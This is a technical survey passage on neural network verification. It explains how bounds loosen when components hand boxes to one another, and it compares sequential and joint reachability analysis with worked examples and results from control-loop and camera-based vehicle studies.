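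A sampled range always lies inside the true range, and in high dimensions it can be far too narrow. For example, suppose a function sums 784 inputs, each between −1 and 1. Its true range is [−784, 784], but 1,000 random samples typically stay within about ±55 because the positive and negative inputs largely cancel. Compared with the samples, an exact bound can therefore look about 15 times too wide. But the true range lies between the sampled range and any sound bound, so if those two are close, the bound is tight.

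*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* makes a similar check in its radio experiment, sending one image from each of ten classes 30 times between two real radios. The largest observed error for each image was 38% to 65% of the proven bound. The 30 errors for an image were almost identical, so the transmissions probably covered only a small part of the allowed disturbances, and the results do not show that the bound is up to 2.6 times too wide.

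### Splitting the input

If a bound is too loose, the verifier can divide the input set and bound each part separately. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show that the direction of the cut matters. Their example computes the larger of two inputs, x and y, both in [0, 1]:

max(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x).

The exact range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 2], and symbolic intervals give [0, 1.5].

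The usual approach halves the range of one input at a time. After n halvings of x, the part nearest to 1 still has an upper bound of

1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1).

The upper bound is 1.33 after one halving and 1.11 after three, but it never reaches 1. Halving y as well does not help, because some part always contains the corner x = y = 1, where the second ReLU is unstable. Ordinary splitting can therefore prove that the output is at most 1.01, for example, but not that it is at most 1.

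Hjort and Rezine instead cut along the line y = x. The second ReLU is active on one side, where the output is x + (y − x) = y, and inactive on the other, where the output is x. Both outputs are at most 1, so these two parts are enough for the proof.

In general, the method picks an unstable ReLU and splits the input region where that ReLU's linear bound crosses zero. It then describes each part in new coordinates, one of which measures the distance from the cut, and finds the coordinates' ranges with a linear program in the input variables alone. It also records which ReLUs have become stable. In the example, the bound in the new coordinates is still 1.5. Only a second pass in x and y, with the second ReLU marked as active, lowers it to 1.

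On the ACAS Xu networks, this took up to 100 times fewer splits than ReluVal, an earlier tool that halves one input at a time. Fewer splits do not necessarily mean a shorter running time, because each new cut also requires solving linear programs.

Kern and colleagues keep the ordinary splits but choose the input whose split should most reduce the error at unstable ReLUs. They recommend their method for networks with few inputs. Halving every input once gives 32 parts for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. With so many inputs, splitting unstable ReLUs is more practical.

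### Selection rules

Running the network on some inputs before computing bounds is worthwhile, because a single violation shows that the property does not hold. Hjort and Rezine test a point in every part of the input, usually its centre.

Interval arithmetic should supply the first bound because it takes little time and the later methods can reuse its boxes. It proved nothing on the decoder, so it is unlikely to finish many proofs on a network without interval training.

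For the properties that remain, back-substitution with fixed slopes is a good next step, since it proved as many properties as α-CROWN on the decoder. The verifier can then optimize the slopes for any that fail, starting with those whose bound is closest to the required limit. If the inputs form a ball, affine-image propagation is better, and the Lipschitz product is worth trying first if the network has a small Lipschitz constant.

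None of these experiments compares affine forms with back-substitution on the same network, so the choice between them has to be based on how much computation each requires. Back-substitution suits a property that involves one or a few outputs, especially when interval arithmetic leaves few unstable neurons. Affine forms suit a chain with many intermediate quantities whose ranges are needed, because a single forward pass computes all of them.

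If linear bounds also fail, the verifier can split the input when there are only about five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, preferably along the boundary of an unstable ReLU, but it should split the ReLUs when there are hundreds. If the first bound is very far from the limit, as with α-CROWN on balls, a tighter relaxation or a better description of the input set will probably help more than splitting. On the decoder, describing the rotation correctly raised the number of proofs from 19 to 192.

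## What is lost when one component hands a box to the next

A bound on a chain can be loose because the verifier overestimates the outputs of a single component, for example at an unstable ReLU, or because it passes the next component a set containing combinations of outputs that never occur together. Bounding each component more tightly reduces only the first error, and the second remains even if those bounds are exact.

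### Exact components, loose chain

In the running example, suppose a complete verifier analyses each component exactly. For x in [−1, 1], it finds that a and b each range over [0, 1] and passes this box to component 2. Over the box, s = a + b ranges over exactly [0, 2]. Both steps are correct, but the verifier cannot prove that s ≤ 1.2, which holds because the true range of s is [0, 1].

Analyzing component 2 more precisely does not rule out s = 2, because the box contains the point a = b = 1 and component 2 maps that point to 2. Splitting the box does not help either, since one of the parts still contains that point. Splitting the chain's input at zero does rule out s = 2. For x in [0, 1], b is zero and a ranges over [0, 1], so s ranges over [0, 1]. The same holds for x in [−1, 0] with a and b swapped.

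Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, used input splitting to prove that a ground robot avoids two obstacles over 52 time steps. Splitting the initial set into 648 parts made the boxes passed from step to step tight enough for the proof, which took 33,696 one-step calculations, 540 seconds and all 32 GB of the computer's memory.

Handing a box to the next component loses information only if later components use at least two related quantities. Suppose a perception network passes on a single number, such as a distance, and nothing later in the chain uses the original input again. Because the network is continuous, its output takes every value between its minimum and maximum. The exact range therefore contains only reachable values, and passing it on loses nothing.

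A control loop does not meet this condition, even with a single command, because the plant combines the command with the state from which the controller computed it. Some methods bound the commands first and then apply the extreme commands at every state. Everett and colleagues consider this too conservative, since a controller would almost never issue both extremes at the same state. Their method keeps linear bounds on the command in terms of the measurement and substitutes them into the plant equation, so that terms in the state can cancel, as in the earlier loop with u = −0.5x. This removes the loss between controller and plant. The loss between time steps remains, because the method still passes a fixed set from one step to the next.

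### Box, affine form or no handover

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) distinguishes two relations that a box discards at each time step. One is between different variables at the same time, such as a and b. The other is between values at different times, such as the output d and the original input x. The next table shows how three kinds of handover between components treat these relations.

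| What the verifier passes on | s | d | d − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, with exact analysis of each component | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] |
| Affine forms, replaced by new symbols | [0, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−2.5, 2.5] |
| Affine forms, with the same symbols kept | [0, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Nothing: exact analysis of the whole chain | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | 0 |

An affine form preserves the relation to x only if the analysis of component 2 keeps the same symbols. If the verifier treats the zonotope as a plain set of points and describes it with new symbols, the new description preserves how a and b are related, but not how either depends on x.

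The handover adds no loss when the symbols are kept, because the calculation is then the same as affine arithmetic on the whole chain. The extra width of d comes entirely from relaxing the two ReLUs in component 1. Keeping the symbols requires tools for both components that can read and write affine forms, and a tool that accepts only boxes forces a concretization.

Some loss remains with any convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. The smallest convex set around the reachable pairs (a, b) is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the next component computes the smaller of a and b, which is zero for every reachable pair. The triangle also contains (0.5, 0.5), so even an exact analysis of that component over the triangle gives the bounds [0, 0.5].

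*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difficulty for a robot that passes an obstacle on one side or the other, depending on where it starts. A single convex set that covers both paths also overlaps the obstacle. The paper's method avoids this by starting from the obstacle and working out which earlier states could lead to it.

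### Sequential and joint analysis defined

A verifier that analyzes the composed components together passes no box between them, so it loses nothing at the interface. *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) shows that this gives tighter bounds than analyzing the components one at a time for a broad class of methods, but not for all.

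They call any method that computes a sound output bound from a bounded input set a propagator. Let P(X; f) be the bound that a propagator P computes for a function f over a set X. For a loop xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) that starts in X₀, the two analyses are:

- Sequential: R₀ = X₀ and Rₜ₊₁ = P(Rₜ; f).
- Joint: Rₜ = P(X₀; f ∘ … ∘ f), with t copies of f.

The function f may combine several networks, such as a perception network, a controller and a model of the plant. If a disturbance acts at every step, the joint analysis treats each step's disturbance as a separate input to the composed model.

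The result applies to propagators that solve an optimization problem or do something equivalent. The problem has a variable zₖ for the output of each layer and a set of constraints Sₖ that relates zₖ to the outputs of the layers feeding into it. The verifier minimizes a linear function of the final output under all these constraints. Minimizing an output y gives its lower bound, and minimizing −y gives its upper bound.

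Methods differ in the constraints they use for a ReLU with input z ∈ [l, u] and output y. Mixed-integer programming describes the ReLU exactly with an extra variable m that can only be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z − (1 − m)l, y ≤ mu.

These conditions force y = z when m = 1 and y = 0 when m = 0. Linear programming instead uses the triangle around the graph, and back-substitution uses one line above the graph and one below.

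Constraints are separable if those for different layers share no auxiliary variables such as m. Each Sₖ then describes only its own layer, and one can split the constraint list at any boundary between components.

### Why joint bounds are at least as tight

Suppose the verifier concretizes the output zₖ of one component. It chooses directions c₁, …, c_N, finds the minimum Jᵢ of cᵢ·zₖ for each, and passes on the set of points z with cᵢ·z ≥ Jᵢ for every i. A box around (a, b) uses four directions, which give the lower and upper limits of a and b. The verifier then minimizes the final output over this set.

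Chen and colleagues write both stages as one larger problem. The minimum in each direction cᵢ can occur at a different input, so they give each direction its own copy of the input and of the first component's variables. A point zₖ may enter the second component if cᵢ·zₖ ≥ cᵢ·zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ for every i, where zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the value in copy i.

A feasible point of the joint problem is a single set of values that satisfies every constraint in the chain. If we use these values in every copy, the copies satisfy the first component's constraints because the original values did, and the inequalities between the copies and zₖ hold as equalities. Every feasible point of the joint problem therefore gives a feasible point of the sequential problem with the same final output.

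The sequential problem thus includes every possibility in the joint problem, and perhaps others. Its minimum cannot be higher than the joint problem's, nor its maximum lower, so the joint bound is at least as tight. Repeating the argument at each boundary extends this result to a chain of any length.

In the running example, the sequential problem can reach s = 2 by using x = 1 in the copy that maximizes a and x = −1 in the copy that maximizes b. The joint problem has only one x, so s cannot exceed 1. Chen and colleagues use the term "concretization error" for the loss from enclosing an intermediate set with a limited number of directions. This loss can be zero, as it is for d, whose range is [−1, 1] in both exact analyses.

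Adding directions reduces this error. If component 1 also supplies the bound a + b ≤ 1, the box shrinks to the triangle from the last subsection and s ≤ 1 follows. Chen and colleagues also found, on a network with two state variables, that using eight directions instead of the four that define a box narrowed the gap between sequential and joint bounds. However, each direction requires another optimization, and useful directions are hard to find when there are many variables. In the running example, the useful direction is a row of component 2's weight matrix.

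### Which methods qualify

The theorem covers several of the methods from earlier sections:

- Mixed-integer programming qualifies, as do all other complete verifiers for ReLU networks, because they solve an equivalent problem.
- Linear programming with triangles qualifies, along with methods that solve its dual, an equivalent problem with the same optimum.
- Back-substitution qualifies because its bound equals the optimum of a linear program with two lines per neuron.

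Chen and colleagues do not list affine forms with fixed slopes, but the same argument applies to them because the range of an affine form is the exact optimum over its noise symbols. Interval arithmetic already passes a box between all layers, so it gains nothing from joint analysis unless the verifier merges linear layers across the boundary between components.

With forward propagation of linear bounds, joint analysis can give looser bounds than sequential analysis. Chen and colleagues could not find a separable optimization problem that forward propagation solves, and they give an example of the looser bounds. They trained a ReLU network to imitate the Rayleigh–Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables, and bounded its states without disturbances. Joint analysis gave smaller boxes than sequential analysis with backward bounds, but larger ones with forward bounds over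 two steps.

In the running example, forward propagation from x bounded the third component's output, s − d = 2b, by [−1, 2] instead of the exact [0, 2]. If the verifier passes a box for (a, b) to the remaining two components, a and b become the input variables, and the forward bounds are s = a + b and d = a − b. The a terms in s − d cancel, giving exactly [0, 2]. The box discards the relation between a and b, but that relation is not needed to bound this output, and restarting from a and b preserves a cancellation that propagation from x misses.

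### The cart-pole experiments

Chen and colleagues measured the effect on a cart that balances a pole, with time steps of 0.05 seconds. In one experiment, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons approximates the whole closed loop. In the initial box, the cart's position varies by 0.2 m, its speed by 0.2 m/s, the pole's angle by 0.07 radians (4 degrees) and its angular speed by 0.2 rad/s. The verifier uses linear programming with triangle relaxations of the ReLUs.

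The other experiment keeps the components separate. The plant is a linear equation plus a corrective tanh network with 50 hidden neurons, and the controller is a ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons. A disturbance of up to 0.05 acts on each state variable at every step. Here the verifier uses back-substitution.

| | One network, linear programming | Separate components, back-substitution |
|---|---|---|
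| Sequential boxes | quickly too loose; shown for 8 steps | looser; shown for 3 steps |
| Joint boxes | informative for 30 steps (1.5 s of motion) | tighter; shown for 3 steps |
| Sequential solver time | 3.1 s for 8 steps | 1.01 s for 3 steps |
| Joint solver time | 161.3 s for 8 steps | 2.22 s for 3 steps |

With linear programming, joint analysis took 52 times as long over the same eight steps. With back-substitution, it took only about twice as long, but over a shorter horizon, and both analyses became too loose to use after three steps. Removing the interfaces therefore does not make up for a weak relaxation inside the components. Chen and colleagues plot the boxes but do not give their widths, so the experiments do not show how many times narrower the joint bounds are.

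### Relaxations that differ between the two analyses

The proof uses the same constraints Sₖ in both analyses. In practice the constraints often differ, because the relaxation of a ReLU depends on the limits l and u, and a joint analysis usually gives narrower limits. Chen and colleagues treat l and u as given and the lower slope α as a parameter that the user sets. They do not discuss what happens when these values differ between the two analyses, although the verifier in the linear-programming experiment computes the limits itself.

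This does not matter for mixed-integer programming, because its constraints describe the ReLU exactly for any valid limits. Linear programming is also safe if it computes all limits in the same way, because a triangle over a narrower range lies inside the triangle over a wider one. By the theorem's argument, the joint limits at the first layer after the boundary are at least as narrow, so the triangles there are at least as tight. The same reasoning then applies to each later layer.

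Back-substitution with slopes chosen by a rule is different. Suppose component 2 caps s at 0.75 before passing it on:

c = min(s, 0.75) = s − ReLU(s − 0.75).

The usual rule chooses α by whether the ReLU's input range extends further above or below zero, so the two analyses get different slopes:

| Analysis | s | Input to the new ReLU | α | Computed range of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, box for (a, b) | [0, 2] | [−0.75, 1.25] | 1 | [0, 0.75] |
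| Joint | [0, 1] | [−0.75, 0.25] | 0 | [0, 1] |
| Joint, with α set to 1 | [0, 1] | [−0.75, 0.25] | 1 | [0, 0.75] |

With α = 1, the lower line is s − 0.75, so c ≤ s − (s − 0.75) = 0.75, which is exact. With α = 0, the lower line is zero, so c ≤ s ≤ 1. The joint analysis gives a narrower range for s, but this makes the rule switch to a worse slope, so the final bound is looser than the sequential one.

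This does not contradict the theorem, because the two analyses use different constraints, but it means the guarantee does not automatically cover DeepPoly or CROWN as people usually run them. Optimizing the slopes restores the guarantee if the search finds the best ones, since the bound then matches the one from linear programming with the same limits. A verifier can also run both analyses and intersect the results, which adds little running time because the sequential one is much faster.

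Another solution is to reuse the same relaxations. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) first computes a box for each time step and encloses the plant's nonlinear functions between piecewise linear bounds over that box. It then uses the same bounds in the joint problem. It encodes the controller's ReLUs exactly, as mixed-integer constraints, so the theorem's assumption holds.

### What boxes do inside a joint analysis

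A joint verifier also computes boxes, since it needs l and u for every ReLU. It uses them only to determine which lines are valid, so they do not cause the same loss. In the running example, the upper lines for a and b contain x, which cancels when the verifier adds them, leaving s ≤ 1. A sequential verifier replaces each line with its largest value, 1, before adding, and gets s ≤ 2.

Akinwande and colleagues analyze control loops in two passes. The first computes a box for the state at every time step, and these boxes set the ranges for the relaxations. The second carries linear bounds across the steps, expressed in terms of the initial state and the disturbances.

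Boxes that are too wide still loosen the relaxations, as in the earlier example of ReLU(s − 1.5). They can therefore reintroduce a weaker form of interface loss, which can grow along a chain if the boxes keep widening.

### Interface loss in control loops

Sidrane and colleagues test an inverted pendulum system whose components are represented almost exactly. The controller's ReLUs have exact constraints, and the bounds on the plant's nonlinear functions are within 2% of the true values, so little is lost within a time step. The pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.2 radians and must stay above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps.

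Boxes passed on after every step were too loose to prove this for either of two controllers, but analyzing up to ten steps jointly proved it for both. For the larger controller, the joint analysis took just under 12 minutes, compared with under 4 for the step-by-step one. The improvement was smaller for a model car and for a cart driven by a rotating weight, partly because Sidrane and colleagues had to concretize more often to keep those problems solvable.

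Putting the final outputs in a box also loses information if the property involves several of them. In an adaptive cruise control benchmark, the distance to the car ahead must be at least 10 plus 1.4 times the speed of the following car. A final box would combine the shortest distance with the highest speed, even if they never occur together. Sidrane and colleagues can avoid this by adding the violation of the property as a constraint and checking whether any solution exists. This was also faster than computing the sets of states, taking 77 seconds instead of 99 for the pendulum and 79 instead of 232 for the rotating weight.

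A comparison by Akinwande and colleagues suggests how useful it is to pass more information than a box between components. Their tool, CLIPPER, reports the states at each step as a box and uses joint analysis when the boxes aren't enough to prove the property. CORA, an established tool for control systems, uses zonotopes. The table gives running times on five of twelve benchmark problems.

| Problem | State variables | CLIPPER, boxes | CORA, zonotopes |
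|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 s | inconclusive |
| Airplane | 12 | 14.6 s | inconclusive |

In the unicycle and navigation problems, the set of states rotates as the vehicle turns. Akinwande and colleagues think the wrapping effect likely explains CORA's advantage there, since CLIPPER has to split these problems into more parts to compensate for its loose boxes. They attribute CORA's failures on the other two problems to the amount of computation, which grows with the number of state variables and the size of the network. The tools also differ in how they analyse the network and the plant, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of handing over boxes.

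Joint analysis of a whole run is often impossible. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) names scalability as its main challenge, and when Rober and How tried joint analysis on all 52 steps of the ground robot, the computer ran out of memory.

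## Building and verifying one model of the whole chain

To analyse a chain jointly, a verifier needs a single model that maps the chain's original input to the quantity the property is about. Building one mostly means connecting existing files, but an error at an interface changes the function that the verifier analyses, and some ways of writing a component make its bounds much looser or slower to compute.

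### Shapes and scales at the interfaces

Each component expects its inputs in a particular shape, order and unit. A perception network might output a distance in metres, while the controller expects a fraction of the maximum distance. The program that runs the system often converts one to the other outside both networks, so a model made by joining only the network files lacks that conversion.

*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) shows how scaling affects a property of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The property limits one output to 1,500, but the network outputs a scaled value v, which corresponds to a real value of about 373.95v + 7.52. The limit on v is therefore about 3.99. A verifier that checked v ≤ 1,500 instead would prove almost nothing about the aircraft.

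Such conversions are linear, so the neighbouring layers can absorb them. Suppose the first layer computes Wz + b, and each input is scaled as z = (x − m)/r. The merged layer then has weights W/r, with each column divided by its own r, and constant b − W(m/r). It takes x directly, so the conversion adds no extra layer or error.

CAISAR, which translates one specification into the formats of nine verification tools, writes the scaling as separate operations on single numbers instead. Verifiers work best on large arrays, so this form slowed them down. When the inputs were already scaled, the tool PyRAT proved six of ten ACAS Xu properties. When the scaling was part of the model, PyRAT proved two of these six and timed out on the other four.

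### Joining the graphs

Most verifiers read the ONNX format, which stores a network as a computation graph whose nodes are operations and whose edges carry arrays of numbers between them. Joining two components means replacing the input node of the second graph with the output node of the first.

If a later component also needs an earlier value, that value gets an edge of its own past the components in between, known as a skip connection. Alberti and colleagues give an example with two networks:

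nn₂(nn₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + nn₁(x₀) > 0.

CAISAR turns the left-hand side into one graph with the inputs x₀, x₁ and ε. The graph contains nn₁ twice, an addition for x₁ + ε, and a node that combines the two inputs of nn₂.

Not every tool fully supports skip connections. A ReLU layer can carry x through without a skip connection by using the identity x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), but the right-hand side is the output d of the running example, which some methods bound loosely. Shifting x first works better. If x is at least −1, then x = ReLU(x + 1) − 1, and this ReLU is always active, so it adds no error.

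Many non-neural components also fit into the graph. A linear plant is a linear layer that takes the state and the command. ReLUs can express minimum, maximum and clamping functions, as with min(s, 0.75) earlier. A smooth function such as a sine needs a verifier with a linear relaxation for it. ONNX has an operator for conditional branches, but Alberti and colleagues note that verifiers rarely support it.

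The finished model's only free variables should be the chain's original input and any disturbances. If an intermediate value remains a free input with its own range, the model contains a box handover. This is a particular problem for images, because a 32 × 32 greyscale image would add 1,024 independent variables. In the generator and discriminator benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the joined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, which control the distance to the vehicle and the surroundings. The property applies to the chain's last output and is often encoded as one more linear layer.

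### An aircraft that steers by camera

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, apply this approach to control loops with a camera. No formula gives all the images that a camera might take in a given state, so they replace the camera with a generator network. Its inputs are the state and a few latent variables, which vary the surroundings. The proofs cover every image that the generator can produce from the allowed inputs, but they don't show that real images resemble these.

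Their first system keeps an aircraft near the centre of a taxiway. The state consists of the sideways distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. With steering angle φ, the plant follows

p′ = p + vΔt sin θ and θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,

where the speed v is 5 m/s, the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 m, and Δt is 0.05 s. The controller issues a new steering command once per second, so the plant equations run 20 times per command. The generator and controller together have eight fully connected layers and process images of only 8 × 16 pixels.

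Cai and colleagues divide the states into a grid of 128 × 128 cells. The verifier starts from a set of cells, computes where each one can lead, and marks every cell the result touches. It repeats this from the marked cells until the set stops changing. Marking whole cells is a form of concretization, and it adds states the aircraft cannot reach.

The earlier method, the baseline, first bounds the steering angle over a whole cell. It then combines the largest heading error with the largest steering angle, and the smallest with the smallest, even if the controller never produces these pairs. The new method composes the generator, controller and plant for one control period, which keeps the relation between state and command. It can also compose two periods, which Cai and colleagues call unrolling, and restart from marked cells only after every second period. It must still compute the states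 after the first period, since a violation could occur there.

| | Baseline | One composed step | Two composed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reached from one cell after two steps | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells in the final, settled set | 661 | 383 | 240 |
| Time until the set settles | 22 s | 22 s | 26 s |

The baseline's final set is 175% larger than the one from two composed steps. Composition accounts for only part of the drop from 661 cells to 383, because the new method also describes the sets more precisely than boxes do. Both composed versions use the same analysis, so the further drop to 240 cells comes from restarting half as often.

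All three methods prove that the aircraft settles near the centre line. The choice of method matters more in two harder versions of the problem, where the aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centre. With grid cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the method with two composed steps produced a proof. With a controller that had less training and steers back more slowly, the baseline failed after 15 seconds of motion, but one composed step was enough for a proof.

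### An infinite bound from the tangent

Cai and colleagues first tried to add the plant equations to the network as a layer and bound the whole model with α,β-CROWN. The attempt failed, even though the tool has relaxations for both sine and tangent.

The tangent grows without limit as its input approaches π/2 (about 1.571 radians) and jumps to large negative values beyond it. If φ lies in [1.4, 1.5], then tan φ lies in about [5.8, 14.1]. If a looser bound gives [1.4, 1.6], the range includes π/2, and tan φ has no finite bounds. In the experiment, the verifier's first range for φ included π/2, so its bound on the next heading was infinite.

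A looser input range usually widens the next bound by a limited amount. Near a pole, however, a slightly looser range can include the pole and leave the output unbounded. Division has the same problem when the denominator's range includes zero. If the real vehicle has a steering limit, one remedy is to include it in the model as a clamp before the tangent. Interval arithmetic then keeps the tangent's input range within that limit, however loose the earlier bounds are.

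### Star sets and linearized dynamics

As an alternative, Cai and colleagues first used the verifier nnenum to analyse the generator and controller exactly. It splits the unstable ReLUs and returns a union of star sets, and the network is linear on each one. Each star set describes the state and the steering angle using the same coefficients, so the relation between them carries over to the plant.

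The second part replaces the plant equations with linear ones plus an error term. Around a chosen angle φ*, the tangent satisfies

tan φ = tan φ* + (1 + tan² φ*)(φ − φ*) + R,

where the remainder R equals tan ξ (1 + tan² ξ)(φ − φ*)² for some ξ between φ and φ*. Interval arithmetic gives a range for R. Suppose φ lies in [0.1, 0.3] and φ* = 0.2. Then

tan φ ∈ 0.203 + 1.041(φ − 0.2) + [0, 0.0034].

The plant multiplies this error by (v/L)Δt = 0.05, so the heading error is at most 0.00017 radians, or about 0.01 degrees, per update. The linear part maps a star set exactly, and the error becomes a small additional disturbance. Because the range of φ comes from an exact analysis of the network, overapproximation does not push it across the pole.

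For one starting grid cell, verifying the whole chain as one model reduced the number of cells reached after one step from 18 to 13. However, this approach requires a moderately sized network that uses only ReLUs.

### A car that brakes by camera

The second system is too large for exact analysis. A car approaches a stopped vehicle and must stop before reaching it. The state consists of the distance d, up to 60 m, and the speed v, up to 30 m/s, and the state space is divided into a grid of 100 × 100 cells. One version uses convolutional networks, with eight convolutional layers across the generator and controller. The other has 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers, the main component of transformers. Its colour images contain 24 times as many values as those of the taxiing system.

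The plant is linear here, so Cai and colleagues add it as a layer and verify the combined model with α,β-CROWN. They search for a bound through a series of yes-or-no questions. Simulations show which cells the car reaches, and the verifier tries to prove that the car reaches no others. If the proof fails, they enlarge the range of cells and try again.

These results show which cells can lead to which. The method works backwards from collisions and marks every cell that might lead to one. All unmarked cells are safe. The next table gives the number of cells, out of 10,000, for different control frequencies.

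| Controller | Unsafe in simulation | Safe with one step | Safe with two | Safe with three | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional, 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional, 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer, 10 Hz | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

(A table in the paper's appendix swaps the 5 Hz and 20 Hz labels, but the main text and its percentages match the order above.)

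At 20 Hz, the verifier cannot prove any cell safe with a single composed step, not even the cell where the car is farthest away and slowest. Each cell spans 0.6 m of distance and 0.3 m/s of speed. This one covers distances from 59.4 to 60 m and speeds up to 0.3 m/s, so the car moves at most 0.015 m in one step of 0.05 seconds. A car near the cell's edge can still cross into the next cell, and the method then marks all 0.6 m of that cell as reachable. The same thing can happen at each later step, so the reachable set advances up to 40 times as fast as the car can and eventually reaches the obstacle. With two composed steps, the verifier can prove the farthest, slowest cell safe.

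Lowering the control frequency has a similar effect. The car brakes slightly less well, and the number of cells that are unsafe in simulation rises by 1.7% at 10 Hz and 4.4% at 5 Hz. But the state changes more between concretizations, so rounding to whole cells adds less error per second of motion.

The number of cells the verifier proves safe depends mainly on the time between concretizations. At 0.1 seconds, it proves 384 cells safe with two steps at 20 Hz and 390 with one step at 10 Hz. At 0.2 seconds, it proves 2,892 with two steps at 10 Hz and 2,859 with one step at 5 Hz. Halving the frequency therefore gives nearly the same result with half as many copies of the network. The proof applies only to the slower controller, so this helps a designer who can still choose the frequency, but not someone who has to verify an existing 20 Hz system.

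### The cost of longer unrolling

The running times below are totals for all cells. Cai and colleagues summed them across machines with different processors, so the comparisons are rough.

| System | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, exact analysis | 51 h | 3,955 h | not run |
| Braking, convolutional | 125 h | 169 h | 374 h |
| Braking, transformer | 2,631 h | 3,113 h | 3,609 h |

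For the taxiing system, composing a second step raised the average time per cell from 11 seconds to over 14 minutes, a factor of 77. Exact analysis must follow every combination of on and off ReLUs that can occur, and the second copy of the network multiplies these combinations. Each step also adds two latent variables, because the surroundings may change between steps.

With α,β-CROWN, verifying three steps took only three times as long as verifying one for the convolutional network, and 1.4 times as long for the transformer. But Cai and colleagues found that going beyond three steps was impractical because the composed network became too large. Three steps cover 0.15 seconds of driving at 20 Hz.

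The grid also limits the method, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each of four variables into 100 intervals gives 100 million cells. One convolutional step took an average of 45 seconds per cell, so at that rate the whole grid would take over 140 years of machine time.

### Plants described by differential equations

A plant model can also be a differential equation, which describes the state at every moment, not just at fixed steps. Its solution usually has no formula to add as a layer. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, keep separate tools for the plant and the network but improve the bounds passed between them.

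Their plant tool uses Taylor models, which describe each quantity by a polynomial in variables that range over [−1, 1], plus a fixed interval for the remaining error. Their network tool uses zonotopes, which have only linear terms. Passing boxes between the two would lose information in every control period.

Schilling and colleagues give this example of a Taylor model with no remaining error:

p₁ = 0.6x₁² − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 1.7,

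p₂ = 0.6x₂² + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 1.2.

To convert it into a zonotope, they keep the linear terms and enclose only the squares. Since 0.6x₁² and 0.6x₂² both lie in [0, 0.6], each becomes 0.3 plus a new symbol with weight 0.3:

p₁ = 2 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.3e₁,

p₂ = 1.5 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.3e₂.

These forms bound p₁ + p₂ to within 2 of its centre, 3.5. A box around the same zonotope would bound it only to within 2.6.

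The conversion back to a Taylor model is exact because e₁ and e₂ each affect only one quantity and can become that quantity's error interval, while the other terms become the polynomial. The same conversion does not work for zonotopes in general, so Schilling and colleagues define a structured zonotope, which has one symbol per variable for the shared part and one for each variable's own error.

Each control period then has four steps:

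1. Evaluate the plant's Taylor model at the sampling time and convert a copy into a structured zonotope.
2. Propagate this zonotope through the network.
3. Reduce the result to a structured zonotope, convert it into a Taylor model of the commands, and combine it with the existing Taylor model of the state.
4. Propagate the combined Taylor model through the differential equation until the next sampling time.

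The third step uses the state's original Taylor model rather than the converted copy, so the state keeps its nonlinear terms from one period to the next. Schilling and colleagues say this preserves most dependencies. The commands' Taylor model has its own variables, so the method appears to lose the relation between a command and the state that produced it.

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023) avoid such conversions by describing every part of the loop with affine expressions in shared symbols. They also extend the method to polynomial expressions.

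Schilling and colleagues tested their method on a unicycle model with four state variables and a controller of 500 neurons, over 50 control periods. The method narrowly failed to complete the proof from the whole initial set, but succeeded in 93 seconds after the set was split into 24 parts. Sherlock, which replaces the network with a polynomial and so needs no conversion, took 526 seconds without splitting. NNV, which treats the plant analysis as a black box and loses many dependencies, ran out of memory.

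On an oscillator with a rotating weight, however, Sherlock took 30 seconds and the new method took 2,040, because the new method's zonotopes were loose and it had to split heavily. Sherlock's bounds diverged on a double pendulum and an airplane model, both with several commands. On the pendulum, they diverged after seven control periods even when each dimension was split into 30,000 pieces.

### Tool support for several networks

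Alberti and colleagues also used CAISAR to test a property of two classifiers in sequence, where the first network's output is the second network's input. The second network must still choose the correct class when each value in the first network's input changes by up to 0.01. CAISAR merged the networks and passed the result to three verifiers with a time limit of one hour. Maraboupy, the Python version of the tool Marabou, returned "invalid", while nnenum and PyRAT timed out. Marabou could not read the merged graph because it does not support one of the graph's operators.

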